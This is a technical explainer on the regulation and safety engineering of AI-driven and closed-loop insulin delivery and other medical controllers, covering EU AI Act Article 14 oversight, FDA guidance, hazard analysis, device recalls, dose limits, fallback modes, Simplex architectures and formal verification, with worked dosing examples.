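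An AI planner is harder to classify. Under the MDR, software that drives a device or influences its use goes into the same class as that device, so a planner that adjusts an insulin pump would be in class III. Software that is independent of any other device comes under Rule 11, and its class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A developer might argue that a planner is independent if it only advises a clinician, but it would probably still be in class IIb or III because a wrong insulin ratio can cause serious harm.

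The MDR sets binding requirements about the people who use a device, though it has no general article on human oversight. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible. Devices for lay users must suit their users' skills and means, and devices that monitor a patient's clinical condition must have suitable alarms to warn of danger. These duties apply to an insulin system whether or not it uses AI.

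### Article 14, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. A class III insulin system needs this assessment, but its controller may not count as an "AI system" under the Act. The definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the Act's explanatory recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people. A neural network meets the definition, but a controller with fixed, preprogrammed settings may well not. Controllers that forecast glucose with a model of the body are a borderline case.

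For systems that do qualify, Article 14 sets out human oversight in five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider, here the device manufacturer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the *deployer* (the organisation or professional that uses the system) to carry out, or both.

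Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) *Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies.* The adult in the insulin example would need to know that the controller can't fix a loose tube by ordering more insulin.
- (b) *Stay aware of automation bias*, the tendency to believe an automated system's output without checking it. The clause singles out systems that make recommendations, so it applies directly to a clinician who reviews a planner's proposal of 9 g per unit.
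- (c) *Interpret the output correctly.* The same clinician would need to see the readings behind the proposal.
- (d) *Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.* Nobody can take back insulin that the pump has already delivered, so the patient needs a way to refuse or reduce a dose beforehand.
- (e) *Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.* Simply switching off an insulin pump is not safe for long.

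Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm certain results of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. It does not apply to medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action of a medical device. Supervision can be enough if it suits the risk, so a controller that makes 96 decisions a night may not need someone to approve each one. It is unclear what "effectively overseen" means while the patient is asleep. The most plausible reading, which no court has tested, is that the system must watch for the problems that need a person and reliably wake someone when they occur.

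Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act's definition of a deployer covers a hospital that runs an AI-based ventilator, but it excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, such as an adult who wears an insulin pump at home. In the insulin pump example, the patient does most of the overseeing, so the manufacturer has to make oversight workable through the design, the instructions and the training it offers.

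### What applies now, and what may change

Article 14 does not yet bind manufacturers of medical devices. The requirements for high-risk AI in such products were due to apply from August 2027, but the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval of the amendment in June.

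One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A manufacturer designing for Article 14 today therefore has no harmonised standard that defines adequate oversight.

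MDCG 2025-6 is the main document on how the MDR and the AI Act overlap. The Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities, published this question-and-answer guidance with the EU's AI Board in June 2025. It explains that the two laws apply together, and that being high-risk under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR. The manufacturer can keep one quality system and one set of technical documentation for both laws, and the notified body can check compliance with both in one assessment. The guidance predates the 2026 amendments, so the amended Act is the source for application dates.

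The bigger uncertainty is whether Article 14 will ever apply directly to medical devices. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed reforming the MDR. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, lists the best-known changes: lower classes for some devices, an end to the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates, faster routes for breakthrough devices and more predictable review times. The proposal would also move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of products, so the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would no longer apply to them directly. The Commission could instead add similar requirements to device law through later legislation.

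In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing companies, objected to this change and called it an "exit" of the whole sector from the AI Act. Its members earn money from testing and certification, so they have an interest in keeping the requirements. But the concern is reasonable, because the MDR covers alarms and use errors but has no equivalent of the AI Act's clauses on automation bias or on overriding an AI system's output.

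As of early December 2026, the reform was not law. The European Parliament's health committee had largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. National governments agreed on a position on 8 December, according to TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*. Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a common text. Until they do, a developer planning a European launch after August 2028 would be wise to design for Article 14, because most of what it requires is good practice anyway and adding an override or a better display late in development is expensive.

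### The main standards

Four standards guide much of the practical work of compliance in the US and Europe. The FDA recognises all four, so a manufacturer can declare conformity with them in a US submission. In Europe, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Manufacturers should check that list for the exact edition.

| Standard | Subject | What the manufacturer produces | In the insulin example |
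|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management | A risk management file: plan, hazards, estimated risks, controls with proof that they work, a judgement on the remaining risk, and a plan for collecting information after release | An estimate of how often a surplus unit leads to severe low glucose, and the limits that reduce the risk |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Physiologic closed-loop controllers | A specification of the loop and its response, an analysis of disturbances, a defined fallback mode, and a validation plan with results | How far and for how long glucose may overshoot 110 mg/dL after a 60 g meal |
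| IEC 62304 | Software life cycle | A development plan, a safety class (A to C), requirements, a software design, test records, and procedures for maintenance and fixing problems | Class C, because a software fault could kill; tests of the insulin-on-board calculation |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | A usability engineering file: intended users and settings, hazardous use scenarios, an interface specification, and evaluations during and after design | A test of whether users notice that they have entered 70 g instead of 60 |

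The four files need to refer to one another. For example, if a user mistakenly enters 70 g of carbohydrate, the usability file describes the mistake and the screen where it happens. The risk file gives the estimated harm from the extra unit of insulin and a control, perhaps a confirmation screen for unusually large meals. The software file contains the requirement for that screen and the test results, and the closed-loop file shows how far the controller can compensate by cutting background insulin. If an assessor can't trace a hazard through all four files, something is probably missing.

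The committees that wrote these standards did not have machine learning in mind. IEC 62304, for instance, requires manufacturers to specify and test software but gives no method for judging whether training data represent the patients. BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American guide, helps manufacturers apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. It adds examples of hazards, such as biased data and excessive trust in the output, but it is voluntary.

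### How the US and EU texts treat human oversight

US device law has no general equivalent of Article 14 of the EU AI Act. For insulin controllers, the binding requirement is a human factors study showing that intended users can operate the device safely. The FDA's recommendations are broader. In *Technical Considerations*, the agency asks manufacturers to consider four problems that automation can cause in users: automation bias, complacency, loss of situational awareness and loss of skill. Of these, Article 14 names only automation bias.

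The main difference is that Article 14 requires that people be able to do things such as understand, override and stop the system, while the US approach requires a test result. A manufacturer could plausibly argue that it meets Article 14 by supplying a stop button, a clear display and a warning about over-reliance, even if most users slept through the alarm. A US human factors study should reveal this problem if it tests people who are asleep. However, users could pass such a study by operating the controls correctly without understanding why the system recommended a dose. In practice the difference is smaller, because European manufacturers must also address use errors under the MDR, and many run usability tests under IEC 62366-1.

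The EU places duties on hospitals as deployers, whereas US device law mainly regulates the manufacturer. The FDA can still affect staffing through the conditions it attaches to a device, as it did with Sedasys. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum time for a person to respond.

*Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), a set of non-binding principles from the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA, advises developers to focus on the performance of the "human-AI team" and not just the model. For a planner, this would mean measuring how often clinicians approve a wrong ratio with and without the planner's help.

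Great Britain's rules grew out of older EU directives that have no equivalent of the MDR's Rule 22, so an insulin system that is class III in the EU would normally be class IIb there. The government has been planning to reform these rules, so a developer should check the current text before relying on the lower class. Northern Ireland follows the EU's MDR.

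## Finding the hazards

ISO 14971 sets out how to deal with a hazard once somebody has identified it. Identifying one is often harder, because in a closed loop every component can work as designed and the patient can still get the wrong dose. The main hazards of automated insulin delivery are easy to name, and Blauw and colleagues give them as too much insulin and too little. Most of the work is finding the many ways either can happen.

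### A meal entered twice

The adult in the insulin example announces the 60 g meal with glucose at 110 mg/dL, and the pump gives 6 units. The phone screen freezes for a moment. Unsure whether the entry went through, the adult enters 60 g again, and the pump gives another 6 units:

- insulin given: 12 units
- insulin needed: 60 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 6 units
- unwanted lowering: 6 surplus units × 50 mg/dL per unit = 300 mg/dL

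This person's starting glucose is only 40 mg/dL above the hypoglycaemia threshold of 70, and 0.8 units of surplus insulin is enough to lower it that far. The pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The controller can withhold background insulin, but if that normally runs at 1 unit an hour, stopping it completely for three hours offsets only 3 of the 6 surplus units. The remedy is to eat about another 60 g of carbohydrate, but somebody has to notice the surplus first.

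ISO 14971 breaks a case like this into parts. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the surplus insulin. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, such as going to bed with 6 unmatched units under the skin. *Harm* is the injury, which could range from shakiness to a seizure or death. *Risk* combines the severity of the harm with its probability. This separation helps because several causes can lead to the same hazardous situation. For example, a lost message between controller and pump can produce the same 12 units without any mistake by the user.

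Probability also has two parts: how often the hazardous situation arises, and how often it then leads to harm. Suppose that 100,000 people each announce three meals a day and that one announcement in 10,000 is an accidental duplicate. The average user would make this mistake about once in nine years, but the whole group would make it 30 times a day. If one duplicate in ten causes severe hypoglycaemia, the group would have three severe events a day, or about 1,100 a year.

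These inputs are invented, and real teams often have little better data at the design stage. A software fault may have no meaningful probability, so manufacturers commonly assume it will happen and judge the risk by the consequences.

The next step is to choose *controls*, the measures that reduce the risk. ISO 14971 ranks them by preference. The best control is a safer design. For instance, the app could confirm each entry instantly and give each meal its own identifier, so that a repeated command for the same meal can't trigger a second dose. The second choice is a protective measure, such as a prompt when a second identical entry arrives within half an hour, or a limit on the dose. Warnings and training come last.

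If the prompt stopped nine duplicates in ten, about 110 severe events a year would remain. This is the *residual risk*. The standard doesn't supply a number for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer has to judge it against criteria set in advance. The manufacturer also has to check whether the control creates new risks. The prompt would also appear when people take real second helpings, and a user who has dismissed it for ten of those may well dismiss it for a duplicate.

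### Patients, devices and users

In its guidance on closed-loop devices, the FDA sorts the causes of hazards into three groups and recommends that the risk analysis in a submission cover all of them.

*Patient-related hazards* arise when the body responds differently from what the controller's designers expected. Responses vary between people and within the same person over time. Blauw and colleagues note that the effect of rapid-acting insulin peaks at roughly 90 minutes but may last up to eight hours, and that insulin sensitivity can change over periods ranging from hours to years. In anaesthesia, a second drug can change how strongly the patient responds to the first. In oxygen control, the same increase in oxygen can have less effect than it did an hour earlier if lung disease worsens.

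The FDA also asks manufacturers to compare the device with current care. If clinicians normally assess the whole patient before changing a treatment but the device will use a single measurement, the team needs to identify what that measurement misses.

Device-related hazards come from the sensor, the algorithm, the pump or ventilator, and the connections between them. Sleeping on a glucose sensor can lower its readings for 15 to 30 minutes, and the controller may then cut insulin even though blood glucose hasn't fallen. During surgery, electrical cutting tools can distort the EEG signal that an anaesthesia controller depends on.

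Automatic oxygen control for newborn babies has a more basic problem with measurement. The controller is meant to regulate the oxygen saturation of arterial blood, but continuous blood sampling may be impossible, so it relies on a pulse oximeter's estimate. Oximeters can be less accurate at low saturations, when the baby most needs the right amount of oxygen. A sensor that is good enough for a bedside monitor may therefore not be good enough for a closed loop. A nurse can disregard an odd reading, but a controller will act on it unless its designers have provided for bad data.

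*Use-related hazards* include the duplicate meal, an anaesthetist taking over without knowing how much drug the machine has given, and a nurse changing an oximeter probe without noticing that automatic oxygen control has stopped. They also include over-trust and inattention. The FDA recommends analysing the use of the device step by step, but accepts that some of these errors cannot be predicted until people use the device in realistic conditions. It therefore wants clinical studies to record how users respond, including when a fault occurs and the device enters its fallback mode.

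### How a steady reading can hide a decline

A controller can keep a measured value steady while the patient gets worse, preventing the alarm that would have alerted the staff. This is one of the most important hazards in the FDA's guidance, but it appears in the part on user interfaces, well away from the lists of hazards.

Suppose a ventilator automatically holds a patient's oxygen saturation at 94%. At midnight this takes 30% oxygen in the breathing gas, but by 4 a.m. it takes 60% because the patient's lungs are failing. The saturation display shows 94% all night, so its alarm stays silent. Under manual control, either the saturation would have dropped and set off the alarm, or a nurse would have had to keep turning up the oxygen and would probably have asked why.

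A search for broken parts would miss this hazard because nothing has malfunctioned. The patient's decline shows in how much treatment the controller is delivering. The FDA recommends that the display show current and past treatment delivery, with alarms where necessary, and that the device alert the user when it is near its limits, for example when delivery has stayed at the maximum for longer than expected. A warning given only at the maximum would come very late, because a ventilator already delivering 100% oxygen cannot increase it further, and the staff would take over a much sicker patient.

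The same thing can happen with insulin. Glucose that stays near 110 mg/dL overnight looks excellent, but if it took twice the usual background insulin to keep it there, the person may be developing an infection or the tube may be leaking.

### Unsafe commands and wrong beliefs

Traditional hazard analysis examines how each component could fail. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the commands instead. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that it does so because many modern accidents come from unsafe interactions between components that are working correctly.

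The team first decides which losses and hazards it wants to prevent. It then draws a diagram of everyone and everything that gives commands, what they command, and what feedback they receive. For the insulin example, the diagram would include the patient and the clinician as well as the controller and pump. For each command, the team asks how it could be unsafe and why someone or something might issue it anyway, then turns the answers into design requirements.

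*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four kinds of unsafe control action. Here they are for the insulin example:

| Kind | Unsafe action | Possible reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | User announces the same 60 g meal twice | User thinks the app lost the first entry | 6 surplus units, or 300 mg/dL of unwanted lowering |
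| Not given when needed | User eats 60 g and announces nothing | User forgets | No meal dose; glucose rises towards 410 mg/dL unless the controller responds |
| Given too early or too late | User announces the meal an hour late, when the controller has already given 3 extra units for the rise | User doesn't know about the 3 units | 9 units for a 6-unit meal, or 150 mg/dL of unwanted lowering |
| Continued for too long or too short a time | User leaves the exercise setting on all night | User thinks it switches itself off | Too little insulin until morning |

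A component-by-component analysis could easily miss the late announcement. The controller responded correctly to rising glucose, the user entered the right number, and the pump correctly divided it by 10. The overdose comes from two reasonable responses to the same meal. To prevent it, the app could prompt the user for the time the meal began, or subtract the 3 units from the meal dose.

The reasons in the table are mostly wrong beliefs, and software can have the equivalent of a wrong belief. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes how a controller chooses commands using a model of the current state of whatever it controls, and updates that model from feedback. If the model is wrong, a command can be dangerous even when it is executed perfectly.

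Tandem's Control-IQ+ insulin software had a fault of this kind in 2025. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the trouble began when the pump lost its connection to the glucose sensor for a time. If glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, version 7.9 of the software filled in the trend incorrectly and could then give too much or too little insulin. The sensor could be accurate and the pump could deliver exactly what the algorithm ordered, but the algorithm was working from a trend that had never happened. The record covers only 63 pumps, but the FDA put the recall in Class I. (Recall classes run the opposite way from device classes, so Class I is the most serious.)

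STPA can find only hazards that involve something in the diagram. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied it to an insulin system run by a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions score well. The analysis found 17 unsafe control actions, mainly involving too much or too little insulin. It considered four links: the agent setting the dose, the agent setting its timing, the pump delivering insulin, and the sensor reporting glucose. None of these links starts with the patient, so the analysis couldn't identify a duplicate or forgotten announcement as a hazard. Even if such a system needs no announcements, the patient can still exercise or inject insulin from a pen.

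The diagram should also include people who aren't supposed to give commands. The iLet insulin pump has a passcode-protected limited-access mode, but some icons on the locked screen remained active. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump, iLet Dosing Decision Software* (2026) explains that someone could use them to get past the lock and announce a meal or stop insulin delivery.

STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so it doesn't replace the ISO 14971 analysis. The unsafe commands it identifies go into the risk management file as possible causes of harm, and the team still has to judge how severe and how likely that harm is.

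### The meal nobody announced

Forgetting to enter a 60 g meal leaves a person 6 units short of insulin, while entering it twice gives them 6 units too many. After a forgotten meal, glucose climbs over an hour or two, and a hybrid controller automatically raises insulin delivery in response. One missed dose usually means some hours of high glucose, whereas 6 surplus units can make a person unconscious the same evening. Both hazards still need controls, because forgotten meals are probably far more common than duplicates, and frequent high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over the years.

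Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security*, tried to detect unannounced meals from the relationship between glucose and insulin. This has an advantage over checking whether the user pressed a button, because food without insulin looks much the same in the data whether the user forgot to press it or the pump failed.

The researchers used records from an earlier trial of automated insulin delivery, in which participants ate snacks without a meal dose. Twelve people completed that trial, but only five had enough usable snack records, with between 7 and 18 snacks each and 55 in total. For every snack, the researchers used the period from 30 minutes before it to two hours after it as an example of an unannounced meal, and the next two and a half hours as an example of no meal.

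They then used a standard mathematical model of how insulin lowers glucose to calculate how insulin and glucose related across pairs of time points in each stretch of data. They put the results in a grid and converted it to a greyscale image. They trained a small neural network, of a type common in image recognition, to tell the two kinds of image apart. Each patient had a separate network because people respond so differently to insulin.

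The networks classified between 60% and 69% of images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since there were equal numbers of both kinds. The F1 score, which reflects both missed meals and false alarms, ranged from 0.58 to 0.65. The authors call the results promising but acknowledge that the method worked less well for some patients.

The method is too slow to be a usable detector, because each image needs two hours of data from after the snack, and much of the rise has happened by then. The algorithms that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed were typically much faster and caught most meals. The comparison is a little unfair, because snacks are smaller than meals and so harder to detect. But the 60% to 69% may also be too high. The researchers made 1,555 meal images from the 55 snacks, or about 28 per snack. If images of the same snack were in both the training and test data,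 the networks had an easier task than they would in real use. The "no meal" examples all came from the hours just after a snack, so the networks may have learned to recognise the end of a snack rather than an ordinary stretch without food.

False alarms matter as much as missed meals. At an average accuracy of 64%, with errors spread evenly, such a detector would wrongly flag more than a third of the periods without food. If the pump responded to one of these by dosing for a 60 g meal, it would give 6 units of insulin the user didn't need, the same hazard as the duplicate meal. Ngabonziza and colleagues propose an alert, which is safer, but a user who gets several false alerts a day will probably stop reading them.

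### Faults that reached patients

The FDA's term "recall" can refer to a correction, such as a software update, so a recall doesn't always mean that users send the device back. Several recent recalls involve insulin systems that gave the wrong dose, or could have, because of a fault in an app, a sensor or an alarm.

The app for the Omnipod 5 pump has had three faults in handling numbers. One, in late 2023, affected the dose calculator in the Android version. Fierce Biotech's *FDA issues Class I recall label* (2024) reported that the calculator could lose a decimal point and give 3 units instead of 0.3. Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023), the manufacturer's letter to users, mentions two reports of adverse events. Another fault, in May 2025, affected iPhone users whose phones were set to a region that writes decimals with a comma. The app didn't recognise the comma, so 0.1 unit could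 become 1 unit. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) lists 122,823 downloads and about 80,000 active users.

The third fault, in September 2025, affected 174,013 units of the iPhone app, according to a later FDA record with the same title. If the user held a finger on an entry field to magnify it while pressing a number key, the app entered the digit twice. With the ratio in the running example, a 6 g snack would become 66 g, and the dose would be 6.6 units instead of 0.6, the same 6-unit surplus as in the duplicate meal. A test in which people type numbers normally would not find this fault. People who need to magnify the screen are the most likely to encounter it, and poor eyesight is a common complication of diabetes.

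Sensor faults can do more damage because users and controllers both rely on the readings. Abbott recalled certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they gave readings below the true glucose level. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. Many people use these sensors without an automatic pump, and the FDA mainly warns about users' own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. In a closed loop, the controller would respond to the false readings by cutting insulin delivery, and it would repeat this error every few minutes.

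In the most recent case, from November 2026, a safety feature became a hazard. Tandem's Mobi pump has an alarm for insulin blockages, but in some pumps it went off when there was no blockage. The pump then stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. A user who slept through the alarm could go hours without insulin. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October.

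Some Omnipod 5 pods had the opposite problem and could deliver too little insulin without any alarm. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* reports 476 serious injuries and no deaths as of 17 April 2026. A more sensitive blockage alarm will miss fewer real blockages but stop more pumps that are working properly, so the risk analysis has to cover both errors.

These injury counts come from reports associated with a fault, which may not have caused every injury. Calculating injury rates would also require knowing how many people used the affected devices and for how long. The counts are still valuable to other manufacturers. The FDA recommends that a company building a closed loop from existing products check the recalls and injury reports for each product, and consider how the same fault would behave when a controller, rather than a person, acts on the result.

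## Limiting the controller and falling back to a person

No hazard analysis finds every cause of a wrong command, so manufacturers also build in protections that work regardless of the cause. Some limit the commands the controller can issue. Others check its input data, alert a person, or switch the device to a safer mode until that person takes over.

### Limits on the dose

The FDA suggests setting a maximum and a minimum for what a closed-loop device delivers, and limiting both how fast delivery can change and the total delivered over time. The minimum can matter as much as the maximum. For example, a machine that mixes oxygen with anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air.

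Each limit catches a different error. A maximum of 10 units per dose would stop a misplaced decimal point from turning 6 units of insulin into 60, but it would allow ten 6-unit doses in a row, which only a limit on the total would prevent.

The FDA suggests that the total include whatever the device has delivered "but the body has not yet responded to". For insulin, this is the insulin on board. Suppose the adult in the insulin example took 6 units for the 60 g meal an hour ago and now has a glucose of 180 mg/dL. If insulin wears off evenly over six hours (real pumps use a curve), 5 units are still on board:

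- correction for the high reading: (180 − 110) ÷ 50 = 1.4 units
- after subtracting insulin on board: 1.4 − 5 = −3.6, so the pump gives 0 units

Glucose is high only because the food is acting faster than the insulin. The original 6 units are enough to bring it back to 110 mg/dL, and another 1.4 units would take it down to 40.

This rule doesn't help with the duplicate meal entry if the pump subtracts insulin on board only from the correction. When the user enters the 60 g again a few minutes later, about 6 units are on board and glucose is still 110:

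- meal part: 60 g ÷ 10 g per unit = 6 units
- correction part: 0 − 6 = −6, so 0 units
- total: 6 units

The correction was already zero, so the rule had nothing to reduce. Subtracting the insulin on board from the whole dose would block the duplicate, but it would also underdose people who really do eat twice. Someone who ate another 60 g an hour after the first meal would need 6 new units but get only 1, because the 5 units on board would be subtracted even though the first meal still needs them.

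A limit on the total has a similar problem. Anyone who sometimes eats 100 g of carbohydrate needs the pump to allow 10 units within half an hour. With that limit, the duplicate would still deliver 4 surplus units, enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. A dose limit cannot establish whether there was a second meal, so the pump needs another way to check.

### Bad signals and alarms

Dose limits also don't help much if the sensor is wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether the sensor can detect a poor signal, how it passes that information to the controller, and what the controller does about poor or missing data.

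A basic safeguard is to check whether each reading is physically plausible. If glucose seems to fall from 110 to 60 mg/dL in five minutes, the user is more likely to be lying on the sensor than to have had a real drop that fast. Pausing insulin for 15 minutes is still sensible, because a short pause does little harm if the reading is false. But if the reading suddenly jumps upwards, the controller should wait for confirmation before giving extra insulin, because it can't remove insulin once delivered.

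Slow errors are harder to catch because a sensor whose calibration drifts by a few mg/dL a day can pass every plausibility check. The FDA suggests that some devices may need to monitor the sensor's performance and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode.

If a manufacturer relies on an alert to reduce a risk, the FDA recommends evaluating the alert as part of the alarm system, using the alarm standard IEC 60601-1-8 or an equivalent method. A phone notification used this way may therefore need the same scrutiny as a bedside alarm.

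### Fallback modes

When a fault stops automatic control, the device still has to do something. In an FDA example, a drug pump whose sensor becomes disconnected alerts the user and continues at a preset rate. In addition to the usual exit criteria, the pump needs to show the patient's recent vital signs, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem.

Whether it is safer to stop or continue insulin after a fault depends on the patient's glucose and surplus insulin. Suppose the adult's normal background insulin is 1 unit an hour and the glucose sensor fails. With glucose at 110 mg/dL and no surplus insulin, continuing at 1 unit an hour should keep glucose roughly steady, while stopping would eventually let it rise by about 50 mg/dL for every hour missed. But with 3 surplus units on board, the pump should stop for about three hours. A fallback mode that always does the same thing will therefore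 be wrong for some patients, and a better design uses the data the controller had just before the fault.

The FDA recommends that a fallback mode never impede the user from safely taking over. A pump would not meet this recommendation if it locked its screen while restarting, or if a nurse had to find a rarely used menu quickly to keep the patient safe. Manufacturers should consider the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and then verify that users can perform the expected tasks. The entrance criteria apply again before automatic control resumes, and they should account for any treatment the user gave in the meantime.

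### A simple controller in reserve

A fallback mode usually responds to a fault. In the Simplex design, a simple controller also takes over when a complex one is working but proposes a dangerous action. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes the three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, a verified baseline controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

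This approach depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover stops from speed v in a distance of v² ÷ 2a, where a is its maximum deceleration. Its state is recoverable if that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

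The decision module therefore has to act before the system becomes unsafe. It predicts the state one time step ahead if the proposed action goes through. With s for the current state, a for the proposed action, f(s, a) for the predicted state and R for the recoverable region, the switching condition is:

switch to the baseline controller if f(s, a) is outside R

Phan and colleagues also tried the design on a simulated insulin system, with a baseline controller that gives no insulin at all. For the adult in the insulin example, ignoring food and counting only insulin beyond the normal background, a rough recoverable region would be:

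glucose − 50 × insulin on board ≥ 70

Once insulin stops, each unit that acts lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL and insulin on board by 1, so glucose minus 50 times the insulin on board stays the same. If that value is at least 70, glucose can't fall below 70. Suppose glucose is 180 with 1 unit on board. If the advanced controller proposes 1 more unit, the value would be 180 − 50 × 2 = 80, so the dose can go ahead. If it proposes 1.5 units, the value would be 180 − 50 × 2.5 = 55, so the baseline controller takes over and gives no insulin, and glucose falls no lower than 130.

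Food makes this much harder. An hour after the 60 g meal, with glucose at 180 and 5 units on board, the sum is −70, so the decision module would stop insulin although nothing is wrong. A designer could add 5 mg/dL for each gram of announced carbohydrate that the body has yet to absorb. But the duplicate meal would then look perfectly safe:

- what the decision module calculates: 110 + 5 × 120 − 50 × 12 = 110
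- what the patient actually ate: 110 + 5 × 60 − 50 × 12 = −190

The user's false meal entry corrupts the safety check in the same way as the dose, so a check meant to catch such errors needs independent evidence of the meal, such as rising glucose.

The recoverable region also depends on how the patient responds to insulin. If exercise makes each unit lower glucose by 60 mg/dL instead of 50, the approved dose above would lower the patient's glucose to 60 mg/dL. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common remedy of shrinking the region by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step. For insulin, the margin would also have to cover differences between patients and from day to day. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which covers Simplex systems in general,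 concludes that how engineers characterise this region constrains safe switching.

In the original design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. That would be unacceptable for an insulin pump whose baseline controller delivers no insulin. Phan and colleagues instead return control when a simulation shows that the advanced controller won't trigger another switch soon. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) keeps each controller in charge for a minimum "dwell time", because rapid switching can make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own.

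### What a proof covers

Simplex relies on a verified baseline controller, so it matters what the verification proved. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property in every case the proof's assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the cases tried.

A proof about an insulin system may cover only the software, showing, for example, that the program always subtracts insulin on board as specified. This doesn't show that the formula suits the patient. A proof that glucose stays in range has to include a mathematical model of the body, and it holds only for patients whose bodies respond like the model.

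Some proofs give a probability. In *Automated Synthesis of Safe Digital Controllers for Sampled-Data Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, Shmarov, Bartocci and colleagues (2019) designed insulin controllers using a model with nine quantities, a noisy sensor and three meals of random size and timing. They aimed for at least a 95% probability that glucose would stay between about 72 and 288 mg/dL for 24 hours and end very close to 110. For their best controller, the 99% confidence interval for this probability ran from 94.2% to 99.2%, so they could not confirm that it met the target. A controller that met the target exactly would still fail on about 18 days a year, and 288 mg/dL is a generous upper limit.

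### The Glycemic Safety Tube

A stronger guarantee appeared in May 2026. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved that their controller keeps glucose within a fixed range permanently, without meal announcements. They used the Bergman minimal model, a long-established description of glucose and insulin in three equations:

- dG/dt = −S × G − X × (G + Gb) + D
- dX/dt = −P2 × X + P3 × I
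- dI/dt = −n × (I + Ib) + u/V

G is how far glucose is above the person's basal, or resting, level Gb. X is the strength of insulin's effect on the body, and I is how far insulin in the blood is above its own basal level Ib. D is glucose arriving from food, u is the pump's delivery rate, and V is the volume the insulin spreads through. The constants S, P2, P3 and n differ between people. In the first equation, glucose drifts back to its basal level by itself, falls faster when insulin is acting, and rises with food.

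The controller works through the equations in order. It uses glucose to calculate how much insulin action is needed, then how much insulin in the blood would produce that action, and finally how fast to run the pump.

The theorem assumes that the patient's constants lie within known ranges, that food never arrives faster than a known maximum, and that the system starts inside its limits. Only glucose has a sensor, so the controller has to estimate X and I, and its errors must stay within known bounds. Six inequalities linking all these quantities must also hold. If all these conditions hold, glucose never leaves the chosen range and the pump never exceeds its maximum rate.

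The proof shows that glucose can't cross either edge of the range. At the upper edge, the controller commands the maximum insulin action, and one inequality requires this to remove glucose faster than the largest allowed meal supplies it. At the lower edge, the controller commands no insulin action, so the body has to raise glucose on its own faster than the insulin still acting lowers it.

That second requirement is strict. With the paper's average value for S, 0.028 per minute, and a basal glucose of 80 mg/dL, glucose at 70 mg/dL rises by 0.028 × 10 = 0.28 mg/dL per minute, or about 17 mg/dL an hour. For the adult in the insulin example, surplus insulin acting at a third of a unit an hour would cancel this rise. If a person reached 70 mg/dL with 5 units of insulin on board and no food left to absorb, their glucose would keep falling.

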